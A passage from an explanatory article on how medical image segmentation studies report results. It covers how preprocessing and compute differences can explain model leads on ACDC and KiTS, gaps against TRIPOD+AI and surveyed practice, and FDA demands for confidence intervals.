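- the rule that turns a model's output into a prediction
- the metric, the averaging and the method for estimating uncertainty

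Their software also saves the number of right and wrong pixels for every image and class. If researchers publish these counts, others can average them differently or compare two models case by case without retraining.

Differences in preprocessing can account for a model's entire lead. On ACDC, a version of MedNeXt scored 92.65 and nnU-Net's ResEnc L scored 91.69. When Isensee and colleagues resampled the scans for nnU-Net to the resolution MedNeXt used, nnU-Net scored 92.64. Comparisons should also report computing power. On one fold of KiTS, the same team raised the score of Auto3DSeg's SegResNet from 83.7 to 87.8 by changing its settings and increasing its training time from 40 to 247 GPU-hours. A smaller version of nnU-Net reached 87.9 in 11 GPU-hours.

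TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, covers part of this list. Under it, researchers should describe how they divided their data and give confidence intervals for performance. Surveys of segmentation papers don't measure how well researchers follow this guideline, which is for prediction, but they do show how far common practice is from such a standard. Of 100 recent papers that Tang and colleagues examined, 73% had no significance test and 84% didn't test the model on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Cross-validation also seems rare. According to Eve and colleagues, fewer than 14% of the 10,963 studies in the healthcare reviews that Kolasa and colleagues analysed were reported to use it, though reviews may leave out such details.

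Regulators are stricter than journals and conferences. André and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies seeking approval for AI-based medical devices. Hardly any of the MICCAI segmentation papers discussed earlier reported them.
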